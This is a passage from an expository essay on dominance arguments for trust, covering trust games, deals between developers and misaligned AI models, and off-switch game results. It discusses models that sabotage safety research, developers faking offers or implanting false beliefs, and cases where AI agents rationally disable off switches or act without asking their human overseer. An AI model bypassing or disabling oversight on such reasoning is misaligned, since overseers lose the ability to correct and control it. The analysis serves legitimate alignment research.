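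But many trustees honoured the trust, presumably because they cared about something besides money. In the two versions where withholding trust brought £0, trusting would have earned more than withholding on average only if more than half of trustees had honoured it. Fewer did, so withholding was still the better choice. In the version where withholding cost £1.50, trusting earned more if over a quarter honoured it, and 52 per cent did. A trustor in that version who assumed that nobody would choose the less profitable option would have been wrong to withhold trust. To use elimination, a trustor has to know both what the trustee's goals are and that he pursues them sensibly.

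An argument of this form appears in a debate about whether AI developers could make deals with their own *misaligned* models, which have goals the developers didn't intend. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical deal in which a developer gives money to a foundation that will further a model's interests. In return, the model stops sabotaging safety research and demonstrates how it is misaligned. The paper focuses on models that have little chance of seizing power themselves and may soon be replaced by more capable successors with different goals. Such a model might gain a lot from an agreement with humans if it could believe the offer.

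Nardo (2025), in *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, sets out a reason why it shouldn't. An employee at an AI company proposes offering a model shares in the company, on condition that a panel of judges finds in about ten years that it followed its instructions. A colleague replies that the company could show the model forged contracts and train it on invented records of earlier deals. The model would behave in the same way and the company would keep the shares. The general argument has four premises:

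1. For every honest deal, there is a deceptive alternative that the AI can't distinguish from it.
2. The AI will therefore behave in the same way in both cases.
3. The deceptive alternative always costs less.
4. If it produces the same behaviour at a lower cost, the developer should choose it.

An honest deal is therefore never the developer's best strategy. An AI that can follow this reasoning, and thinks the developer is rational, will conclude that any offer it receives is fake. It will then behave no better than it would have without an offer, so the deception doesn't work either.

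The following table gives invented figures for one such deal, with the developer's payoff first and the AI's second:

| | AI cooperates | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine offer** | 6, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Fake offer** | 10, −2 | 0, 0 |

A fake offer is better for the developer whether the AI cooperates or refuses. The AI therefore rules out a genuine offer, sees that cooperating with a fake one would give it −2, and refuses. Both get 0, whereas an honest deal would have given them 6 and 3. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, the AI does better by cooperating if the offer is genuine.

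### Replies to the strategy-stealing argument

The argument holds only if the AI can't detect a fake, the developer's conduct has no effect on later dealings, and the developer can't bind itself to pay.

Dominance reasoning requires the AI's conduct to be independent of which offer the developer makes, and premises 1 and 2 together ensure that it is. If the AI can sometimes detect a fake, its conduct depends on the offer, and the two columns can no longer serve as the states in a dominance argument. If it accepts genuine offers and any fakes it doesn't detect, then with the figures above, a fake offer is worth less to the developer than a genuine one when the chance of detection is above 40 per cent.

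Readers of Nardo's post doubted that developers could produce convincing fakes so easily. An AI might ask for evidence that the developer can't easily fabricate, such as having a particular outsider broker the deal. One reader cited a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a single misplaced "the" in an instruction about emails made the scenario look suspicious. But an AI that is merely suspicious will also reject genuine offers, so it can benefit from an honest deal only if it can recognise one.

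*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives a reason to think that some models could judge whether faking the evidence for a deal would have cost more than keeping the deal. A model doing AI research inside a company would need accurate knowledge of the field, including how well developers can implant false beliefs in models, and it could use this knowledge to make that judgement. The paper acknowledges that current models are not in this position, because developers can tamper with everything a model learns, in training and in use. Training on tens of thousands of invented documents can already implant plausible false beliefs at moderate cost. Premise 1 is therefore a serious problem for deals with today's models, and the paper suggests halting some research on deceiving AIs so that later models have a better chance of recognising honest offers.

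Premise 4 covers only how this AI will behave now, but later models, employees and the public may learn whether the developer kept its word. If a record of honesty is worth more than 4 to the developer, the genuine offer in the table becomes better than the fake one when the AI cooperates, so deception no longer dominates. Stastny and colleagues recommend building such a record through deals that pay out at once, and Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues for refraining from some lies to AIs so that promises to them can be credible. But one of Nardo's readers worried that the early deals would be small and that large ones might come when the relationship was about to end, which is when a good reputation is worth least.

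Binding the developer is difficult because an AI isn't a legal person and can't enforce a contract. Stastny and colleagues hope that the foundation would help, since its trustees would have a duty to represent the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company, just as an insured trustor has to trust her insurer. They also suggest offering better terms to make up for the AI's doubt. If the AI's gain from a genuine deal rises from 3 to 8, the chance that the offer is genuine only has to exceed 20 per cent, not 40. But better terms can't persuade an AI that is certain the offer is fake, and Stastny and colleagues note that an implausibly generous offer may be harder to believe.

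Immediate payment avoids more of the difficulty. The *Taxonomy* favours payments that the AI can verify and the developer can't take back. If the AI receives 3 in this form when it delivers its work, it ends up with +1 even if the rest of the offer is fake, so cooperating dominates refusing. Insurance changes the payoffs in the same way. Immediate payment suits work that the developer can check straight away, such as evidence that the model is misaligned. It is less suitable for buying a promise not to seize power later, because the developer would be paying for something it can't yet verify. The AI may also break its promise. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, contends that a superintelligent AI would have no practical reason to keep a deal it made before it became so capable.

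After these replies, the strategy-stealing argument still holds when a developer who loses nothing by cheating makes a single offer that the AI can't check. The replies don't save its general conclusion that honest deals are never the best strategy. If AIs disbelieve every offer they can't verify, the developer gains nothing from fake offers and has good reason to look for an honest offer that an AI can verify.

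### Whether this is trust at all

Some accounts of trust imply that a successful dominance argument isn't an argument for trust. Bentzen's informal account comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. As Bentzen quotes him, Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, holds that trust is possible only where the damage may be greater than the advantage sought, and that otherwise the choice is simply a matter of rational calculation. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter for the evening are trusting in this sense, because they could lose far more than they would gain from a night out.

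By this standard, the insured trustor isn't trusting anyone to honour the bargain, since she gains even if the trustee betrays her. Even the original table, with a possible gain of 6 and a possible loss of 4, wouldn't describe a case of trust. The objection is weaker against Bentzen's method. The Victim who resists could still die by torture, although he leaves that outcome out of his reasoning because he trusts the Hero. Bentzen cites this danger as the reason his example meets Luhmann's condition.

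The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi objects that the benefits of trusting someone can't be reasons for full trust. In *The Reasons of Trust* (2008), she argues that people fully trust someone to do something only to the extent that they believe he will do it. A belief can rest only on reasons that bear on whether it is true, and the fact that trusting someone would be useful, or would strengthen a friendship, doesn't bear on whether he will do what he is trusted to do. People therefore trust less when they depend more on reasons of this kind.

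She illustrates this with a woman and a man who agree to meet for dinner. The woman learns that the man's friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening and begins to doubt that he will come, but she goes to the restaurant anyway. When he arrives and hears about her doubts, he could fairly complain that she hadn't trusted him. Hieronymi would say that the woman *entrusted* her evening to him without fully trusting him. A dominance argument based on compensation is an extreme case of this, because it would give the insured trustor a reason to go ahead even if she were sure of betrayal.

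Both objections concern what counts as trust. They don't settle whether the agent should rely on the other party, which is the question in the decision table. Hieronymi grants in a note that entrusting consists of actions, which can be fully justified even when confidence in the person is not. The trader can have an excellent reason to hand over her fruit without believing that she will see the stranger again.

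Hieronymi's objection also applies less to Bentzen's Victim. The Victim thinks the Hero has most reason to help and will act accordingly, so his reason for believing that the Hero will help bears on whether that belief is true. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that trusting beliefs rest on the other person's reasons for acting, together with an assumption that the person is competent and means well. The Victim's belief has roughly this form, but Hieronymi thinks the central reason may be the fact that someone is relying on the trustee, and the Hero would help whether or not the Victim relied on him.

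The distinction between trusting and relying can still affect the decision, because a trustee may behave differently if he notices that someone is relying on him without believing in him. And sometimes trusting someone involves no separate act of relying on them. Hieronymi imagines a friend who is accused of a serious mistake and asks to be believed when she says she is innocent. A dominance argument could justify defending her in public or lending her money for a lawyer, but not believing her, because the benefits of believing her are not evidence that she is innocent.

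## Testing the case for deferring to a better-informed party

A trustee who wants exactly what the trustor wants has no motive to betray her. If the trustee also knows more, the trustor may do best by *deferring*, that is, letting the trustee decide whether her proposed action goes ahead. Deferring weakly dominates both acting alone and doing nothing if the trustee shares the trustor's only goal, knows whether the action would serve it, and never makes a mistake. This is probably the strongest dominance argument for trust that doesn't rely on some form of compensation.

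Suppose a junior doctor wants to start a treatment that would either help a patient or harm him. A consultant has seen the test results and knows which. Both care only about the patient's health. With invented figures, the doctor's table is:

| | Treatment would help | Treatment would harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat without asking** | +10 | −10 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Defer to the consultant** | +10 | 0 |

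Deferring is as good as treating if the treatment would help, and as good as doing nothing if it would harm. It is never worse than either option and sometimes better, so the doctor can choose it without knowing how likely harm is. Suppose helping is worth 10 and harming is worth −10. If she thinks the treatment has a 60 per cent chance of helping, treating is worth 2 on average, doing nothing 0 and deferring 6.

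The table has only two columns because it assumes that the consultant approves helpful treatments and stops harmful ones. If she did the opposite, deferring would get the doctor the worst result in each column. The doctor can ignore that possibility because approving a harmful treatment is a dominated choice for someone with the consultant's goal and knowledge. Bentzen's Victim ignores the possibility that the Hero won't help for the same reason.

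Deferring no longer dominates if the consultant can make mistakes. Suppose she is wrong with probability e, whether the treatment would help or harm. If it would help, deferring is worth 10 − 10e on average, which is less than the 10 from treating. If it would harm, deferring is worth −10e on average, which is less than the 0 from doing nothing. The overall average is 0.6(10 − 10e) + 0.4(−10e), or 6 − 10e. This stays above 2, the average from treating, until e reaches 0.4. The doctor should therefore still defer to a consultant who is wrong 39 per cent of the time, but the case for doing so now depends on an estimate of the consultant's reliability.

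The threshold is 0.4 because the doctor would be wrong 40 per cent of the time if she treated on her own judgement. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is best as long as the other party is wrong less often than the agent would be if she acted on her own best guess. A doctor who is 95 per cent sure of the treatment should defer only to a consultant who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

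### Good's theorem on free information

The value of deferring to a perfect consultant follows from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the theorem was meant to answer a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything they know to one based only on knowing who the jockey is, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that an agent who can make a free observation before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who chooses immediately.

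Suppose the agent can choose among several acts, and the observation has several possible results. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the average utility of act j given that result, so that the expected utility of act j is Σₖ f(j, k). An agent who chooses now has to pick one act for all results, so her highest possible expected utility is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent who observes first can pick the best act for each result, which gives her Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The second figure can't be lower, because she could pick the same act whatever she saw. It is higher unless one act is best for every result.

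If the doctor chooses now, her best option is to treat, which is worth 2, while doing nothing is worth 0. Choosing after learning what the consultant knows is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she would treat after good news and do nothing after bad. Deferring is also worth 6, because the consultant does what the doctor would have done with the same knowledge.

Others proved results of this kind before Good. Torsell describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a proof in Savage's 1954 book. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's argument to agents whose new evidence is uncertain.

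The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't usually establish dominance. A free medical test may give a false result, and a doctor who follows it will then do worse than if she had never ordered it. The theorem shows only that the test is worth having by her own estimate beforehand. Testing first is at least as good as not testing in every state only if the result can't mislead her.

The theorem also assumes that the agent makes the final choice. If the consultant's answers were no better than a coin toss, deferring would have an expected utility of 1, but a doctor who only asked for the consultant's opinion could ignore it, treat the patient and expect 2. A free opinion therefore never lowers the doctor's expected utility, but giving someone else a veto can. The doctor can test whether to accept a veto by asking whether a refusal would change her mind. If the consultant is wrong 30 per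 cent of the time, a refusal lowers the chance that the treatment would help from 60 to 39 per cent, and the doctor would no longer want to go ahead. If the consultant is wrong half the time, the chance stays at 60 per cent, so a refusal gives her no reason to withhold the treatment.

An agent may prefer not to learn something even when the information is free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. Learning who the villain is would spoil the novel and leave her with the biography. Good's proof assumes that learning something doesn't change what an act is worth. That assumption also fails for a man who wants to ask his wife whether she would enjoy a surprise party, because asking would spoil the surprise.

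Another counterexample involves the independence condition for dominance arguments. A reliable predictor put $1 in a black box if she predicted that the agent would look out of the window before choosing a box, or $2 in a white box if she predicted that he wouldn't. The other box is empty. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If he does look, he becomes confident that she predicted it and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by his original estimate of the odds. A causal decision theorist should therefore refuse a free look out of the window.

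The theorem also relies on precise probabilities and utilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't generalise to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, which is a problem for an agent whose goals can't be weighed against each other.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) apply similar reasoning to a machine that a person can switch off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. They consider a robot that instead aims to do whatever is best for a particular human, but isn't sure what that is. The human knows how good the robot's proposed action would be for her, but she can't write down her preferences in full.

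The robot moves first and can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. Let U be the value of the action to her, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting gives U, switching off gives 0, and waiting for a rational human gives whichever is larger. Waiting therefore weakly dominates both alternatives, as deferring did for the doctor.

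Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their result in terms of expected value instead of dominance. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E means the average according to the robot's beliefs. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is true even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

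The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of the action's expected value, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is certain of U also has nothing to learn from her, so it will wait only if she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where the robot should not wait, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The right action is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

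Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain of what people want. In the paper's calculations, however, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the human's preferences. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn the preferences that way and decide for itself. This resembles the doctor's preference for an opinion over a veto. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to want the other party's information, but a reason to accept that party's control only if the agent can't get the information another way.

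### How much error an agent should tolerate

A single error rate hides a difference between blocking good actions and allowing bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat the two separately and allow the robot to have any beliefs about the action's value. Suppose the action is good with probability g, with an average gain of G if it is good and an average loss of L if it is bad. The human blocks good actions at a rate a and allows bad ones at a rate b. Waiting is then worth

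g(1 − a)G − (1 − g)bL.

Waiting beats acting if the harm the human prevents, (1 − g)(1 − b)L, is greater than the benefit she blocks, gaG. It beats switching off if the benefit she allows is greater than the harm she allows.

When one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, an overall accuracy figure is little help in deciding whether to defer. In the doctor's example, suppose the treatment would do 100 units of harm instead of 10, and the consultant blocks 30 per cent of helpful treatments and allows 10 per cent of harmful ones. Treating without asking is worth −34, doing nothing 0 and deferring 0.2. If she allows 11 per cent of harmful treatments, deferring is worth −0.2 and the doctor should do nothing. With the original 10 units of harm, deferring to her would be worth about 3.8 in either case, compared with 2 for treating without asking.

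Wängberg and colleagues represent a human who makes mistakes as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed. She and the robot want the same thing when she is right, but when she is wrong she behaves as if she wanted the opposite, which makes the game zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's loss. Her stopping a good action therefore has the same effect on the robot's expected value whether she misjudged the action or wanted it to fail, and either possibility prevents waiting from being dominant.

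In a more detailed model, the chance of a mistake depends on how much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how irrational she is. If β is 1, she allows an action worth 2 about 88 per cent of the time, but an action worth 0.1 only about 52 per cent of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for this kind of human. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is at least as good as the other options if and only if

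|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Suppose the agent expects the action to be worth 2 and β is 1. If the standard deviation σ is 3, the threshold is 4.5 and the agent should wait. If σ is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the agent should act immediately. If σ is 1 but the agent expects the action to be worth −2, it should switch itself off. The threshold is proportional to the variance, so halving the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter.

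For a positive mean, the proof compares waiting with acting. Waiting changes the result only when the human blocks the action, so its average advantage over acting is the average of −U/(1 + e^(U/β)). Agrawal and colleagues rewrite this as the average of an odd function, one for which f(−U) = −f(U), under a normal distribution with its mean lowered from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). The positive and negative parts cancel if and only if the new mean is zero, which gives the threshold. For a negative mean, the same calculation compares waiting with switching off.

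The formula agrees closely with the doctor's example. Her belief about the treatment has a mean of 2 and a variance of 96. An agent with a normal belief of the same mean and variance should wait if β is at most 24. At a β of 24, a person gets a decision worth 10 wrong about 40 per cent of the time, which was the highest error rate the doctor should accept.

Wängberg and colleagues argue that in many cases neither the normal distribution nor this model of error is natural. Under this model, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, which favours deferring. That is reasonable for someone who is careless about small matters, but much less so for someone who lacks information or time. For example, a person who has to judge a stock trade within milliseconds may be just as likely to be wrong about a very costly trade as about a small one.

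### When each party knows something the other does not

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption, while keeping a rational human and a shared goal. In their main example, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives 0:

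| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The human can't tell which kind of code it is, so on version 1.0 she expects −1 and refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects +2 and agrees. The overall average is 1. The pair does best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking but asks about modern code. Legacy code then averages 1, and modern code averages 2.5 because the human allows it only on version 2.0. The overall average is 1.75.

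Always deferring isn't optimal here, even though neither party makes mistakes and their goals don't conflict, because a human who decides everything can't use what only the assistant knows. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it was, she could allow the code only in the two cases where it works, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers if its observations add nothing to the human's, or if it can communicate everything it has observed.

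Making the human better informed doesn't always lead to more deferring. In another version of the example, the operating system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run code A immediately and ask only about code B, which raises the average to 4/3. She can then tell 1.0 from 1.1, so she can block the −5 without losing the +3 from code B on version 1.1. To do this she must know that the code is B, which she can infer from the assistant's question because it asks only about B. If it always asked, she couldn't tell which code it was, and the average would be 7/6.

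Garber and colleagues warn against concluding that an assistant should avoid oversight whenever doing so raises the calculated payoff. The payoffs may leave out something the human cares about, in which case the policy that maximises them isn't the best one for her.

### Several agents deferring to one person

An agent may also have to consider whether other agents will defer. Agrawal and colleagues study two agents that answer to one human. All three have the same goal, but each agent has its own beliefs about what the actions are worth. If the human never makes mistakes and knows the true values, waiting for her decision is weakly dominant for each agent, because it gives her more options and she picks the best one.

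With a human who makes mistakes, the result depends on how the effects of the two agents' actions combine. If the effects simply add together, an agent that would wait when the other agent is switched off should also wait whatever the other agent does, because the other agent's action adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options and so can't change which is best. Agrawal and colleagues show that this also holds for larger groups.

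If the effects aren't additive, agents that would each defer on their own may not defer together. In the paper's example, each of two agents controls an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can approve or stop either one. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second 60 per cent, and the firm's profit is the corresponding weighted average. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a variance of 1. The manager's β is 1.

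Each agent on its own would ask the manager, since asking is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. When both are active, scrapping a campaign is worse for each agent than asking, whatever the other does. The remaining options have these expected values, with the first agent's figure before the second's:

| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
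| **First agent asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Launching is now better for the first agent in both columns. The second agent would prefer to ask if the first agent asked, but it can work out that the first will launch, so it launches too. Iterated elimination therefore leads both agents to bypass the manager, although each would expect a better result if both asked. Asking lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the agent that asks expects to lose money, while launching its own campaign prevents this.

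Agrawal and colleagues test such cases by subtracting the value of the other agent's action alone from the value of both actions together. If the other agent is going to act, the first should wait only if this difference meets the condition for a single agent. For the first campaign, the difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is above the resulting threshold of 0.16, so the agent should launch. Even a small gap between the combined value and the sum of the separate values can change the decision. If σ and β are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 falls below it. If the two actions together produce a bonus of 0.15, the agent's expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it should act without asking.

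The agents in this model choose at the same time and can't communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that letting one agent move first, or letting them exchange information, might help them coordinate on waiting. But the first agent would still need a reason to wait. In the advertising example, it does better by launching even if it is sure the second agent will ask.

### Deferring to an expert's judgement

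Philosophers have studied a similar problem about belief, which is how a person's opinions should relate to an expert's. A common answer, called Reflection, is that when you learn the expert's probability for something, you should adopt it as your own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) objects that this makes it impossible to defer to an expert who may be *modest*, meaning unsure whether her own opinions are the expert ones. If you suppose that her opinions are the expert ones, you must be certain of that under the supposition. She is not certain of it, so your opinions can't match hers.

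A popular repair says to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this principle is too weak. Suppose the expert always gives a probability of 80 per cent to the false one of two possibilities. If she learned that she was the expert, she could work out which possibility was true, so someone who thinks the two equally likely can satisfy the repaired principle. But if he let her choose which possibility to bet 1 on at even odds, she would always choose the false one and he would lose 1, whereas his expected result from choosing for himself is 0.

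Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means being willing to give her power of attorney, because for every possible decision you expect her choice to be at least as good as your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust, under which, if you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, your own estimate should also be at least t. The expert may be modest. For example, if you think two possibilities equally likely, and she would give 90 per cent to the first if it were true and 80 per cent to the second if it were true, you should let her decide.

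Total Trust is a general form of the doctor's test. If the doctor learns that the consultant's estimate of the treatment's value is above zero, her own estimate should be above zero too. If she learns that it is below zero, hers should be at or below zero. She would then want to follow any approval or refusal. A consultant who is wrong half the time fails the test, because the doctor would still expect the treatment to help after a refusal.

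The case for letting a better-informed party choose resembles a dominance argument, but it covers every decision rather than every state. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, a forecaster who is somewhat overconfident but still better informed than the person consulting her. Whatever the payoffs, he does at least as well in expectation by letting her choose as by choosing himself, though he needs to know how her forecasts relate to the truth. He would do better still by hearing her forecast and combining it with what he knows. For example, after hearing her say 75 per cent, his own best estimate is 70.

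An expert with power of attorney in this sense uses her own probabilities but the other person's utilities, so she adds only knowledge. A real consultant also brings her own priorities. If she cares more than the doctor does about avoiding side effects, she may stop a treatment that the doctor would still want after seeing the same test results.

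## Adding goals that can be weighed against each other

The doctor in these examples had only one goal, the patient's health. But a treatment may relieve pain while making it harder to walk, and a doctor who cares about both has two goals. She can still use the ordinary dominance test if she can give each goal a *weight*, a number for how much it matters relative to the other. In each cell of the table, she multiplies the figure for each goal by that goal's weight and adds the results to get a single utility.

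We need a total across goals because people often trust someone for one purpose but not another. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) develops a logic of trust between people and robots. It follows a theory in which trust is relative to a goal, so Alice trusts Bob for a particular goal if she believes he is able and willing to achieve it. She may trust her accountant with her savings but not with her secrets. If one act would give him access to both, she can't rely on him for one goal only, and has to decide whether the act is worthwhile overall.

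### The weighted test

Let gᵢ(s) be the amount by which trusting beats withholding on goal i in state s. It is negative if trusting is worse. If the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are all positive, the total gain from trusting in state s is

T(s) = w₁g₁(s) + w₂g₂(s) + …

Trusting weakly dominates withholding if T(s) is never negative and is positive in at least one state. It strictly dominates if T(s) is positive in every state. The independence condition still applies.

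If trusting dominates on every goal separately, the agent doesn't need to know the weights. Each gᵢ(s) is then zero or more, so a sum with positive weights can't be negative. At least one gᵢ(s) is positive, so the total is positive in that state. But if trusting is worse on even one goal in one state, the argument fails for some weights, because an agent could give that goal almost all the weight.

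The weight on a goal depends on the units used to measure it. An agent who counts money in pence instead of pounds has figures a hundred times larger, so the weight on money must be a hundred times smaller. The claim that money and privacy matter equally therefore has no definite meaning until the agent says how much money would make up for a given loss of privacy. The examples below use invented figures and two goals, with weights w and 1 − w.

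### A loss that insurance doesn't cover

The insured trustor gained 6 if the trustee honoured her trust and 1 if he betrayed it, so trusting strictly dominated. Suppose that she must also tell him a secret, which he will leak if he betrays her. These are her gains from trusting:

| | Trustee honours the trust | Trustee betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | +6 | +1 |
| **Secret** | 0 | −4 |
| **Total, if money has weight w** | 6w | 5w − 4 |

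Trusting is now strictly dominant only if money's weight is above 0.8. With equal weights, she gains 3 if he honours the trust and loses 1.5 if he doesn't, so by Coleman's rule she should trust him only if the chance that he honours it is above one third. If money's weight is 0.2, that chance must be above five sevenths.

A larger insurance payment could restore the dominance. With equal weights, the insurer would have to pay more than 8 instead of 5, because the payment must cover the leaked secret as well as the lost money. This calculation makes sense only if money can make up for the leaked secret, which the trustor assumes by weighting the two goals.

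### When trusting dominates only in total

Trusting can also dominate for an agent with two goals even when it doesn't dominate for either goal alone. A smallholder usually sells some of her vegetables at the gate and gives the rest to hungry neighbours. A driver offers to sell the whole crop for her in town. If he does, she will earn more but her neighbours will go without. If he breaks the agreement and gives the crop to a food bank, she will lose her usual takings but more hungry people will eat.

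| | Driver sells the crop | Driver gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| **Income** | +3 | −1 |
| **Feeding people** | −1 | +3 |
| **Total, if income has weight w** | 4w − 1 | 3 − 4w |

Both totals are positive if w is between one quarter and three quarters. With equal weights, she gains 1 whatever the driver does, because her gain on one goal outweighs her loss on the other. Someone who required trusting to dominate on each goal separately would wrongly reject the driver's offer.

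Testing each goal separately can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose an agent can lend a friend all the money he needs, half of it, or none. Whether or not the friend repays, lending all of it is worth 10 for friendship and 0 for thrift, lending half is worth 8 for each, and lending none is worth 0 for friendship and 10 for thrift. Lending half is strictly dominated on friendship by lending all, and on thrift by lending none. Yet if the two goals' weights sum to 1, lending half has the highest weighted total whenever friendship's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent can safely rule out an option before adding the goals together only if a single alternative is at least as good on every goal in every state, and better on at least one goal in at least one state.

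### When the trustee has a second goal

Weights matter on the trustee's side too. Bentzen's Victim could rely on the Hero because they ranked the outcomes in the same way, which made helping the Hero's dominant option. Suppose the Hero also cares about his own safety, which is worth 2 more to him if he doesn't help. Adding safety to Bentzen's rankings means treating them as measures of how good the outcomes are. The Hero's gains from helping are then:

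| | Victim resists | Victim does not resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared goal** | +3 | +1 |
| **Safety** | −2 | −2 |
| **Total, if the shared goal has weight w** | 5w − 2 | 3w − 2 |

Helping strictly dominates for the Hero only if the shared goal's weight is above two thirds. If the weight is below 0.4, not helping strictly dominates, and a Victim who knows this should not resist. Between 0.4 and two thirds, the Hero should help if the Victim resists and stay away if he doesn't. The Victim should likewise resist only if the Hero helps, so each does best by matching the other, as in the assurance game.

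At a weight of 0.6, for example, the Hero gets 2.4 if both act and 2 if neither does. He should help if he thinks the chance of resistance is above one sixth, while the Victim should resist if he thinks the chance of help is above one half. Below a weight of one half, the game resembles the stag hunt less closely. Each still does best by matching the other, but the Hero would prefer that neither acts than that both do.

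The Victim can therefore no longer predict what the Hero will do just by assuming that the Hero avoids dominated options. He also needs to know roughly how much the Hero cares about his own safety. He doesn't need the exact weight, since any figure above two thirds supports the original argument.

### Deferring to someone with different priorities

A difference in weights can also undo the case for deferring to a better-informed party. In this version of the doctor's decision, the treatment would mainly relieve the patient's pain or mainly improve his movement, and the consultant knows which. The doctor gives the two goals equal weight, while the consultant counts only movement:

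| | Mainly relieves pain | Mainly improves movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | +4 | −1 |
| **Movement** | −1 | +2 |
| **Doctor's total** | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| **Consultant's total** | −1 | +2 |

The doctor thinks the treatment is worthwhile in both states. The consultant will stop the treatment if it mainly relieves pain, so deferring is worth 0 to the doctor in that state and 0.5 in the other. Treating without asking is worth 1.5 in the pain-relief state and 0.5 in the other, so it weakly dominates deferring, even though the consultant knows more and never makes a mistake. The robot in the off-switch game doesn't face this problem with a rational human, because its only goal is to do what is best for her.

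A difference between the consultant's weights and the doctor's matters only if it is large enough to change a decision. If the consultant gives pain any weight between 0.2 and 2/3, she will approve the treatment in both states, and deferring will be exactly as good as treating.

The consultant's knowledge could still make deferring worthwhile if the treatment might also do harm that both the doctor and the consultant want to avoid. Suppose that in a third state it worsens pain and movement by 4 each. Deferring leaves the doctor 4 better off in that state and 1.5 worse off if the treatment would mainly relieve pain. Neither option dominates, and she should defer if the harmful state is more than three eighths as likely as the pain-relieving one.

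All of this uses the doctor's own weights for the goals. If the hospital thinks the consultant's priorities are better, it has good reason to require the doctor to ask the consultant, and her dominance argument gives it no reason to change its mind.

### Concern for the other party

One of an agent's goals may be the other party's welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let a player's utility be her own payoff plus *a* times the other player's. Cooperating with a cooperator costs her 2 and gives him 3 more, so it is worthwhile if 3a > 2. Cooperating with a defector costs her 1 and gives him 4 more, so it is worthwhile if 4a > 1. Her best choices are therefore:

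| Weight on the other's payoff, relative to her own | If he cooperates | If he defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/4** | Defect | Defect |
| **Between 1/4 and 2/3** | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Above 2/3** | Cooperate | Cooperate |

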